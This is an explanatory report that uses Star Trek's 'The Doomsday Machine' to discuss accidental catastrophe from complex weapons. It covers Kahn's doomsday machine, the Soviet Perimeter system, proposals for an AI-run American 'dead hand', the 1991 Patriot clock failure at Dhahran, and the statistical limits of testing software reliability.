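# Accidental catastrophe from complex weapons systems, illustrated by Star Trek's "The Doomsday Machine"

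## The episode, the question and the basic terms

"The Doomsday Machine" is an episode of the American television series *Star Trek* about an automated weapon that destroys whole planets and that nobody controls. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of The Doomsday Machine* on the official Star Trek website, Norman Spinrad wrote it from an outline called "The Planet Eater", and it first aired on 20 October 1967. The episode illustrates the question of whether the complex weapons of real armed forces can cause a disaster that nobody intended, despite everything their builders did to prevent it.

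The starship Enterprise, under Captain Kirk, picks up a distress signal in a region where entire solar systems have turned to rubble. The signal comes from a sister ship, the Constellation, now a wreck with only its commander, Commodore Decker, on board. He had sent his crew of about four hundred to a nearby planet for safety, but the ship's attacker then destroyed the planet. The Enterprise's first officer, Spock, identifies the attacker from the wreck's records. According to Reactor's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2009), it is a robot weapon that smashes planets and digests the debris for fuel, so it can keep going as long as there are planets in its path. It seems to have come from another galaxy, and its course leads through the most densely populated part of this one.

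The machine follows fairly simple rules. According to the plot summary on the fan encyclopaedia Memory Alpha, Spock concludes that it defends a sphere of fixed size and attacks any source of energy inside it. When the Enterprise gets far enough away, the machine stops chasing it and returns to its old course. Nobody is left to switch the machine off, and the ship's weapons don't damage its hull. Decker dies flying a shuttlecraft into its mouth. The explosion weakens it slightly, which gives Kirk the idea of sending in the wrecked Constellation with its engines set to explode. This second explosion stops the machine.

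Kirk guesses that the machine is "a weapon built primarily as a bluff", strong enough to destroy both sides in a war, and he tells the ship's doctor that somebody used it anyway, long ago. He calls it a doomsday machine, which means a device that would automatically destroy both sides, or everyone, if a set condition were met. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had analysed such devices in 1960. Nothing in the episode confirms Kirk's guess, and the crew never learn who built the machine or why, so it can only illustrate an argument about accidents, not serve as evidence for one.

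A disaster is harder to explain when the weapon had safeguards and its builders did not want one. Real armed forces do put limits on their weapons. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, requires reviewers of certain new autonomous systems to check that the design completes its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If the system can't do that, it has to break off or get fresh input from an operator. The planet killer has no such limit. The question is how far such limits can be relied on.

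### Faults, failures and accidents

A fault is a defect in a system, such as a software bug or a worn part. A failure occurs when the system does something other than what its operators intend. A car can run for months with a corroded brake line (the fault) before the brakes stop working (the failure), and many faults never lead to a failure. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2016) points out that a failed system may keep functioning in a very altered way. A gun that jams has failed, and so has a gun that won't stop firing. This report is about the second kind of failure.

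An accident is harm that nobody in the chain of command intended. Suppose a missile battery destroys an airliner. It is an accident if the software labelled the airliner as a bomber and the crew believed it. It is unauthorised use if a lieutenant fired against orders, sabotage if a technician paid by a foreign government altered the software to cause the shot, and a deliberate attack if the battery's own government ordered the shot knowing what the target was. The harm is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Vetting and locks help against the disloyal technician and the lieutenant, but do very little to stop a crew from firing on a mislabelled airliner.

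A war that leaders enter through misjudgment is a fifth category, and it is easier to confuse with an accident. A government might mistake its neighbour's military exercise for the start of an invasion and order its forces to strike first. Every weapon then works as its operators intend. The government is wrong about what its opponent is planning, whereas the missile crew was wrong about what it was shooting at. The two can be linked, as when a government acts on a false warning from a faulty radar. The strike is then deliberate, although the chain of events began with a failure.

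Official usage is looser. The Department of Defense counts enemy hacking, jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes. UNIDIR adopts an earlier version of that definition and calls a failure an accident when it leads to unintended harm to people. By that definition, it could count as an accident if an enemy hacked a weapon and turned it on bystanders. The narrower meaning suits the question better, because the claim at issue is that disasters can happen with no enemy steering the weapon and nobody disobeying. Some cases fall in between. If an enemy jams a radio link only to blind a weapon, and the weapon then hits a bus that neither side wanted to hit, "accident" still seems the right word, even though a hostile act was among the causes.

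The Department of Defense uses "unintended engagement" to mean the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. One example is the airliner that the crew mistook for a bomber. Fratricide is an attack on one's own or allied forces, as when an air-defence crew shoots down a returning friendly jet.

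### Weapons that choose targets, and the people who watch them

The more a weapon does by itself, the less chance people have to catch a failure in time, though a weapon can cause an accidental catastrophe without acting by itself. It therefore helps to name the degrees of autonomy. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, as does a munition that circles over a battlefield until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. A supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon with somebody standing by to stop it, such as a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches the display. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for human approval of each target. One example is a homing missile that steers itself toward the particular aircraft a pilot chose.

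The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected. A system meant only for semi-autonomous use does not need the senior review that some autonomous weapons must pass. Because the distinction depends on intended use, the same hardware could presumably count as either autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on the orders that go with it.

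The vocabulary is also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the same problem around the Pentagon's own push to put AI into weapons. The definitions above come from the January 2023 version of the directive, and the official American wording may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update.

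A safeguard is any device, rule or person meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm. Examples include a skydiver's reserve parachute and a second officer who must consent to a launch. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists the safeguards in one recent proposal for autonomous weapons, including supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. Some of these would work before the weapon fires and some only afterwards.

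A few more terms describe how safeguards and systems let people down.

- A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables several supposedly independent safeguards or units together. If the same careless person packed both of the skydiver's parachutes, the reserve is worth much less than it seems.
- Automation bias is the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without checking it, as drivers do when they follow a navigation system down a road that is plainly closed.
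- Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. In an old house, a damp outdoor socket may trip the circuit that also feeds the freezer, and nobody connects the two until the food has thawed.
- Tight coupling is a lack of time or slack between one event and the next, so that a failure spreads before anyone can act. Cars driving bumper to bumper at motorway speed are tightly coupled.
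- A normal accident, or system accident, is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident in which several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. One of his main cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

The last term, damage potential, is the harm a failing weapon can do before someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition, fuel or time. A runaway gun with twenty rounds in its magazine can do only the harm of those twenty rounds. The planet killer is the extreme case because it refuels from its targets, so it won't run out of fuel while any remain.

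### Three levels of catastrophe

"Catastrophe" is a slippery word in this debate, because people use it both for a dreadful afternoon and for the end of a civilisation. It helps to separate three levels:

1. A local loss of life. A weapon kills people in one place, perhaps its own crew or the passengers of a bus.
2. Mass fratricide or mass civilian death. One failure, or one flaw that many weapons share, kills on the scale of a battle or a bombed town.
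3. A war between major powers that would not have happened without the accident.

No exact number of deaths separates the first level from the second, and the loss of an airliner with three hundred people on board falls near the border. The third level differs in kind, because a failure that kills nobody could in principle lead to it if a government mistook the failure for an attack, while one that kills many people might not. UNIDIR lists fratricide, civilian casualties and unintended escalation in a crisis as possible outcomes when autonomous weapons fail, which is roughly the same range of outcomes, not sorted by size.

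The levels matter for weighing evidence. A gun that killed its own crew shows that the first level is possible. It is weak evidence for the third, which also depends on how governments react. The hardest part of arguing from the first level to the third is showing how one could lead to the other.

### The argument

The argument that such catastrophes are possible, and that no one can rule them out by careful engineering, has four premises.

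1. Complex systems sometimes fail in ways that their designers and operators did not foresee.
2. Safeguards fail too.
3. A weapon that is active when it fails keeps doing harm until somebody stops it or it runs out of ammunition, fuel or time.
4. Military rivalry can multiply that harm.

A rival may mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. Even before any accident, fear of falling behind rivals may push armed forces towards faster weapons with less supervision. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, includes similar reasoning. According to passages that Bloomberg reviewed and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reprints, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational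 decisions, so the passage concerns a possible future, not present practice.

A reader can accept some of the premises and reject others. Someone might agree that complex systems fail in surprising ways but still think that good safeguards catch nearly all the failures that matter. The first two premises support the claim that some failures will get through, the third concerns how many people die immediately, and the fourth is needed mainly for the claim about escalation to war.

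A little notation shows how much the argument claims. Over some period, say ten years, let F be the event that a weapon fails in a dangerous way, S that the safeguards then fail to stop it, H that it does serious harm, and W that a war between major powers follows. The chance of the whole sequence is

P(F) × P(S given F) × P(H given F and S) × P(W given F, S and H).

(This leaves out other routes to war, such as a government mistaking a harmless failure for an attack.) If the premises are read only as claims about what is possible, they establish only that none of these factors is zero. Prevention therefore can't be perfect, as official policy already accepts. By minimising failure, the Department of Defense means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", since the lowest possible risk would require never attacking anything. But a nonzero risk isn't necessarily large enough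 to worry about. If each factor were one in a thousand, the product would be one in a trillion.

The risk depends heavily on the sizes of these probabilities, which are hard to estimate separately. P(S given F), the chance that the safeguards fail when the weapon has already failed, may be much higher than the chance that they fail on an ordinary day. The flaw that set off the weapon may also have disabled the safeguards, or the operator who should have stopped it may be reading the same wrong display. If so, multiplying the everyday failure rates of the parts would make the system look far safer than it is.

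## Doomsday machines and weapons that cannot be recalled

Herman Kahn used the doomsday machine as a thought experiment in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage in 2014 as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine*. Kahn supposed that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. The device sits deep underground, where no enemy can reach it, and is connected to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the United States, the computer sets off the device. A Soviet leader would know in advance that ordering an attack would kill him and his whole population.

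According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A doomsday machine is about as frightening and inexorable as a weapon can be, and cheap for what it does. Kahn thought coding errors "an important technical consideration", but he granted elsewhere that the machine would keep accidents and miscalculations to a minimum.

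Kahn rejected the doomsday machine anyway because it isn't controllable enough. A failure, he wrote, "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", and nobody gets a chance to intervene. This objection holds even if failures are very rare. He also didn't think removing the computer would make the idea acceptable. Leaders would then control the device reliably, but no government would want to spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over the entire world.

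Kahn also considered a more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, to deter lesser acts of aggression as well as a direct attack. Its computer would monitor world affairs, and the United States would publish a list of everything the Soviets must not do. If they did anything on the list, the machine would destroy the world. But the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. Each list would probably begin by forbidding the other side to have such a machine, so the two lists would be incompatible.

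Kahn's real target was a milder arrangement he called the Homicide Pact Machine, in which an attack leads automatically to the destruction of both countries, each by the other's weapons. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks as a doomsday machine, and that it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

### Why the same property deters and endangers

Retaliation is hard to promise credibly, because once the bombs have fallen it gains the victim very little. In a passage that Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn argued that a president who had time to calm down would see that revenge can't undo the damage, and might prefer to make the best of a bad situation. An attacker could gamble on that. A doomsday machine prevents this by retaliating without a human decision, but it also removes the person who might notice that a faulty sensor had reported explosions that never happened.

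An off switch doesn't solve the problem. An enemy who knows about it can hope the owners will use it, or threaten them until they do. If the owners hide it, the threat works only while the switch stays secret, and the machine is a bluff, as Kirk supposed the planet killer was.

The dilemma is less severe if deterrence doesn't need certainty, and Kahn seems to have thought it didn't. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn held that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage. He also observed that an enemy can never be sure a nuclear power won't use its weapons by accident or in desperation, and that this doubt itself deters to some extent. If a 50% chance of annihilation deters an attacker almost as well as a 100% chance, making the response automatic adds very little deterrence but still exposes everyone to the risk of an accident.

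### A break-even sum

A rough calculation shows how safe a doomsday machine would have to be. Assume that without the machine there is a 1% chance each year of a war that kills 100 million people. The expected toll is

0.01 × 100 million = 1 million deaths a year.

Now add the machine, and assume that any attack or accident sets it off and kills all 8 billion people alive. Let *a* be the yearly chance that somebody attacks in spite of the machine, and *e* the yearly chance that it goes off by accident. Both chances are small, so we can simply add them. The machine lowers the expected toll only if

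(*a* + *e*) × 8 billion < 1 million, which means *a* + *e* < 1 in 8,000.

The combined risk of attacks and accidents with the machine must therefore be 80 times lower than the risk of the war it replaces. Even if the machine deterred every attack, so that *a* was zero, accidents would have to happen less often than once every 8,000 years.

It is hard to see how anyone could establish that. If accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, it would take about 24,000 years without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 8,000 a year. Engineers would instead have to test the parts, simulate attacks and calculate the rest. The accuracy of their estimate would depend on how completely they had listed the ways the machine could go wrong.

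The inputs are invented, and the result moves with them. If the war without the machine would kill a billion people, the threshold rises to 1 in 800, which makes the machine look better. The sum also leaves out things that matter more than the exact figures:

- It counts only people now alive. Killing everyone also prevents all later generations, and anybody who gives weight to that should demand a much lower chance than 1 in 8,000.
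- It assumes that rivals do nothing. If a rival builds a machine too, there are two sources of accidents, and each machine may have only about half the accident rate. Kahn thought that many people would regard building one as the most provoking act short of an attack, so the period of construction could be dangerous as well.
- It ignores smaller wars. The machine might deter some of them, or it might encourage them, if aggressors concluded that nobody would end the world over a border province.
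- It treats the probabilities as known. In practice, the people who estimate *e* may be the people who want to build the machine.

People's intuition seems to match the calculation. Wohlstetter reports Kahn's observation that most people preferred a system secure against accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack over an invulnerable system with a 1% risk of accidental war. Whether this preference is sensible depends on how likely the clever attack is. Kahn himself wanted every nuclear power to accept large sacrifices, even a substantial loss of capability, to make accidents less likely.

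### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

A government can get some of the benefit of a doomsday machine by building forces that would survive an attack, so that nobody has to fire at the first alarm. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, took this view in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960). He did not want forces that "go off like a match in a fireworks factory when the lights start flashing". Surviving missiles are of little use, however, if everyone authorized to launch them is dead.

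In Russia, only the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have the briefcase terminals that transmit permission to use nuclear weapons, and permission requires codes from at least two of them, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). This is a sensible safeguard against one reckless leader, but an attack that killed all three could leave the missiles intact with nobody entitled to fire them.

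Perimeter, informally known as the Dead Hand, was the Soviet answer. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes it as a "partially automatic" system for launching a retaliatory strike if a nuclear attack had wiped out the leadership. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had the job of perfecting it, later gave an account of how it worked:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
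2. It monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet soil.
3. If it finds such signs, it checks the communication links to the General Staff. If they still work, and some time passes (probably between 15 minutes and an hour) without further signs of attack, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the crew on duty in a protected bunker.

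The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, describes a crew of three officers who decide whether to launch its command missiles. These missiles fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear forces. According to Hoffman, the Soviets also drew up a design with no crew but dropped it because they thought it was crazy.

Little about Perimeter is established beyond its existence. Ryabikhin notes that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it existed and was still on duty. The defence ministry's website gives 1986 as the year it was introduced, while West Hawaii Today reports that it was on combat duty from 1985. Its capabilities remain secret, and Ryabikhin treats a report that it relies on artificial intelligence software as unconfirmed.

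Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another on whether a fully automatic trigger ever went into service. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises a Pentagon study, completed in 1995, for which an American contractor interviewed the officials. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Several others, including General Varfolomei Korobushin, said that the automatic trigger was in place, but that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis. Yet Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said that the head of the General Staff had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice.

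These are memories of secret work, recorded years later, and the contractor's analysts acknowledged that recall can be selective. Still, even those who described an automatic trigger said that somebody had to turn it on first. Yarynich's and Hoffman's accounts best fit a semi-automatic system, with people involved at the beginning and the end, which is well short of Kahn's machine.

Perimeter may even have lowered one kind of risk. Yarynich argued that it gave a leader who received an uncertain warning an alternative to launching. He could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. This would also explain the secrecy, since a secret system can't deter an enemy but can still reassure the people who know about it. Whether a Soviet leader would really have waited was never tested.

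The launch conditions offer protection against a false radar alarm because the system checks for explosions on the ground. But the conditions are less independent than they appear. If a Soviet warhead exploded by accident near the General Staff's headquarters during a crisis, with Perimeter switched on, the explosion would both trip the sensors and cut the communication links. The officers in the bunker would then be the only remaining safeguard, and they would have to judge from the same sensor readings and loss of contact with Moscow.

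### A proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (August 2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an automated system of its own because leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. In that time the president must learn of the attack, choose a response and get the order out.

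They considered three other remedies: forces better able to ride out a first strike, a policy of striking first on good intelligence, and putting the same time pressure on adversaries in the hope of an arms control agreement. Their fourth option was artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks, and the software would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct it. They admitted that AI had failed often and was "no panacea". They also said they cared more about getting the country to face the problem than about which option it chose.

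The proposed American system would go further than Perimeter, its proponents pointed out, since it would select the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, acts only after nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the leadership, and then hands the decision to a crew. The American system would have to act on warning data, before anything had exploded, to solve the problem of the six minutes, so a false alarm could be enough to start a war.

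*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summed up the idea as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), the most detailed reply, denied that the new weapons had changed much. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so it gives more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can hit ports but can't reach an air base in Nebraska. O'Brien conceded that cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast are a real danger to Washington, but they have been one for decades.

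O'Brien also objected that the system's data could be unreliable, because an adversary has every reason to feed false information to American sensors before a crisis and to destroy or jam them once fighting begins. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but a Go player always knows where the stones are. O'Brien also doubted that computers could cope with ambiguity as well as people, an argument that is weaker now because AI has improved enormously since 2019. His objection about data has weakened less, because a more capable system can interpret sensor data better but can't recover what a destroyed sensor never sent.

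He listed cheaper ways to keep people in charge, including mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and submarines carrying a letter of last resort (sealed orders from a head of government, to be opened if the government is gone). The letter seems the most telling of these because it keeps retaliation possible after the leaders are dead, as a dead hand does, but gives a captain hidden at sea time to confirm that the attack happened. The argument from speed applies mainly to missiles in silos and bombers on runways, which an enemy might destroy before they leave the ground.

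Official American policy has been consistent with O'Brien's position. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both statements date from the Biden administration, and Russia was not a party to either. The Pentagon's assurance in 2026 that a human is always in the loop was broader and did not mention nuclear launch. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the dead hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

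Promises of human control also don't specify what information the human will see. According to Ryabikhin, the designers of the Soviet missile-warning satellites first planned a visual channel so that an operator could help judge whether an attack was under way, but later removed it. They argued that leading experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be upset. The operator could still use a separate channel to argue that a warning was mistaken. A leader who receives a warning from such a system makes the final decision, but bases it mostly on an automatic judgment.

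### How well the episode fits

Nobody can recall the weapon in the *Star Trek* episode. Its builders seem to be long gone, and no one aboard the Enterprise knows of a signal that would call it off. It also refuels itself, so it won't run down if left alone. Land mines are a real counterpart on a smaller scale. A working mine can kill a farmer decades after the war, when the army that laid it may no longer exist.

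The episode is a much weaker illustration of an accident in a complex system. It shows no bug, since a weapon in perfect working order might behave just as the machine does. It also shows no safeguard failing, and nothing suggests that the builders installed one. The machine may be very complex inside, but the behavior the crew can observe follows a few simple rules, and complexity plays no visible part in the harm. If Kirk's guess is right, somebody set the machine loose on purpose, and the original disaster was an act of war. The builders presumably didn't intend it to destroy planets in another galaxy, so the later deaths might count as an accident. But the cause would be the lack of any limit on where and for how long the weapon operated, which can be explained without a theory of complexity.

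The planet killer is also an odd doomsday machine by Kahn's standards. His device does nothing until a known condition is met, and it deters enemies because they know about it. The planet killer is already moving, and nobody in its path has heard of it or of any condition for avoiding it, so it no longer deters anyone.

The plan that stops the machine, near the end of the episode, is the closer parallel to a real accident. The engineer, Scott, rigs the wrecked Constellation to explode 30 seconds after Kirk presses a switch, and warns him that the countdown cannot be aborted. Kirk is to steer the ship into the machine's mouth, start the timer and leave by transporter, which beams people between ships. After he presses the switch, the transporter breaks down, and Scott gets it working again just in time.

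In this scene, competent people start an irrevocable process for a good reason, and Kirk's escape depends on the transporter. The machine had damaged the transporter earlier in the same battle, so the crew had reason to doubt the repair when they relied on it most. If they could have aborted the countdown, they would only have had to try again after the breakdown. Because they could not, Kirk would survive if the new repair took 25 seconds but die if it took 35. The transporter fails because the script needs suspense, so the scene is not evidence of how often such failures happen, but it does show how an otherwise minor fault becomes deadly when nobody can stop the process.

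## The argument that complexity makes failure more likely

The usual reason to expect breakdowns in real weapons, as opposed to scripted ones, is that they are complex. The argument from complexity to failure has four steps:

1. A system with more parts contains more faults.
2. The possible interactions among the parts grow faster than the number of parts.
3. Tests can cover only a small fraction of the situations that result, so some faults remain when the system enters service.
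4. A failure that is rare in any one use becomes likely over enough uses.

Simple arithmetic supports each step, but under assumptions that don't always hold.

### Parts and faults

Suppose a machine works only if all of its *n* parts work, and each part works with probability *r*, independently of the others. The machine then works with probability *r*ⁿ. If *r* is 0.9999, a machine with 1,000 parts works about 90% of the time, and one with 10,000 parts only about 37% of the time. For the larger machine to work 90% of the time, each part would have to be about ten times less likely to fail.

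Software needs slightly different treatment because it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, that its faults are present from the beginning. Whether a fault leads to a failure depends on the inputs the program receives. So we need to estimate how many mistakes the code contains.

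Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 for some rigorously tested programs. He cites the 2004 edition of Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*, but that edition seems to give a lower average. *Defects Density*, a set of lecture slides by yegor256, quotes it as about 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered software. The range of 15 to 50 presumably comes from the first edition, of 1993, and the figures for rigorously tested code go back to publications of 1990 and 1992. Programming tools and habits have changed a lot since then, so these numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

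Even the low error rates produce many errors in a large program. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, according to Scharre. At 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines, that would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Scharre mentions the space shuttle's software as an exception, because teams of NASA engineers reduced its errors to zero, which in practice can only mean that nobody could find any more. But the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thinks the same labour would be unfeasible for programs with millions. The exception shows that the error rate depends on effort, so a larger program need not contain more errors if its builders can take proportionately more care.

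### Interactions

Parts that work individually can also fail in combination. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so ten times as many parts means about a hundred times as many pairs. If each part can be on or off, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs.

| Parts | Pairs | On/off combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10³⁰ |
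| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10³⁰¹ |

These figures exaggerate the problem, because most parts of a sensible design never affect each other. Suppose engineers divide 1,000 parts into 100 modules of ten, and the modules affect each other only as wholes. There are then 45 pairs inside each module and 4,950 pairs of modules, which makes 9,450 pairs instead of nearly half a million. This reduction holds only if individual parts in different modules don't affect each other. A shared clock, power supply or block of memory can connect parts that are far apart on the diagram, and Perrow called hidden connections of this kind interactive complexity.

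### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

A shared clock was central to a well-documented failure in the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot, the US Army's mobile air-defence system, was there to protect the nearby air base. No Patriot missiles were fired at the Scud, which also wounded 97 people, according to *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* in the Los Angeles Times.

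*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the battery's control computer. When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time to predict where it will be next. The system then processes signals only from that area, called the "range gate", and treats the object as a Scud if it appears there.

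The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds using 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time was too small by about one part in a million. The error grew for as long as the computer stayed on:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
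|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target would lie outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The mathematics of this account is right, but the computer scientist Skeel noticed in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that it leaves something out. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the time of day. If both clock readings are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, a trivial error of about two millimetres over one second of a Scud's flight.

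Skeel found that the programmers had added a routine that converted the time more accurately, to help Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles, which it was not designed for. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but they didn't insert it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the two errors no longer cancelled.

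Either the old conversion or the new one would have been good enough if the programmers had used it everywhere. A reviewer who examined the new routine by itself would have found it better than the old one. The failure came from mixing the two, which makes Dhahran a good example of an interaction between sound or nearly sound parts.

The Patriot failure at Dhahran is a poorer example of a failure that nobody could foresee. On 11 February, Israel sent the Patriot project office data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%, which a simple extrapolation puts at about 20 hours, but the Army didn't use the data to work out a limit. It released a correction on 16 February, and on 21 February warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials presumed that nobody would leave a battery on for so long.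 Restarting it would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Complexity helps to explain why the fault existed, but the vague warning better explains why it was still doing harm two weeks after the Israeli data arrived.

There are two further reasons not to rely too heavily on the case. The battery failed to fire, whereas this report is mainly concerned with weapons that fire when they shouldn't. And an accurate clock might not have saved the barracks, since a Patriot could miss. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the project manager's main documents did not support his claim that Patriots had succeeded against 70% of the Scuds.

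### What tests can show

GAO notes that the Army had designed Patriot to work in Europe for only a few hours at one location, against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. An endurance test would probably have exposed the clock error, and the Army did run one after the war. But testers can't try every condition. Scharre quotes a 2015 report in which the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist concluded that autonomous software has too many possible states and combinations of states to test them all.

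In much of engineering, there is no need to test every case. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20, so one test at a heavy load covers all the lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software lacks this continuity. It tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some identifiable stress gets too high. A program that gives the right answer for two inputs may still give the wrong one for an input between them.

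Testers therefore have to draw statistical conclusions from a sample. If the chance of failure in each test is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, but not that it is much lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, attribute this "rule of three" to papers from 1981 and 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

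By this rule, 3,000 successful trials of a weapon would show that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. To show that it fails less than once in a million, the army would need 3 million trials without a failure. (The 24,000 accident-free years that a doomsday machine would need come from the same calculation.)

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill. Traditionally, such systems had to have a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. At one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for a single failure, and they would need several for a good estimate.

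Fixing bugs as they are found helps less than one might hope. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program still failed on about one input in 1,300 after six bugs were removed. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the one-in-a-billion standard, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

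Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test data of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause trouble, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and running the program for a long time again may be the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't.

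They also worked out what someone should believe who starts out knowing nothing about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

If engineers know nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Engineers usually know something, for example that a similar program has worked well. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that engineers who test a program for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million only if they essentially believed that before they began.

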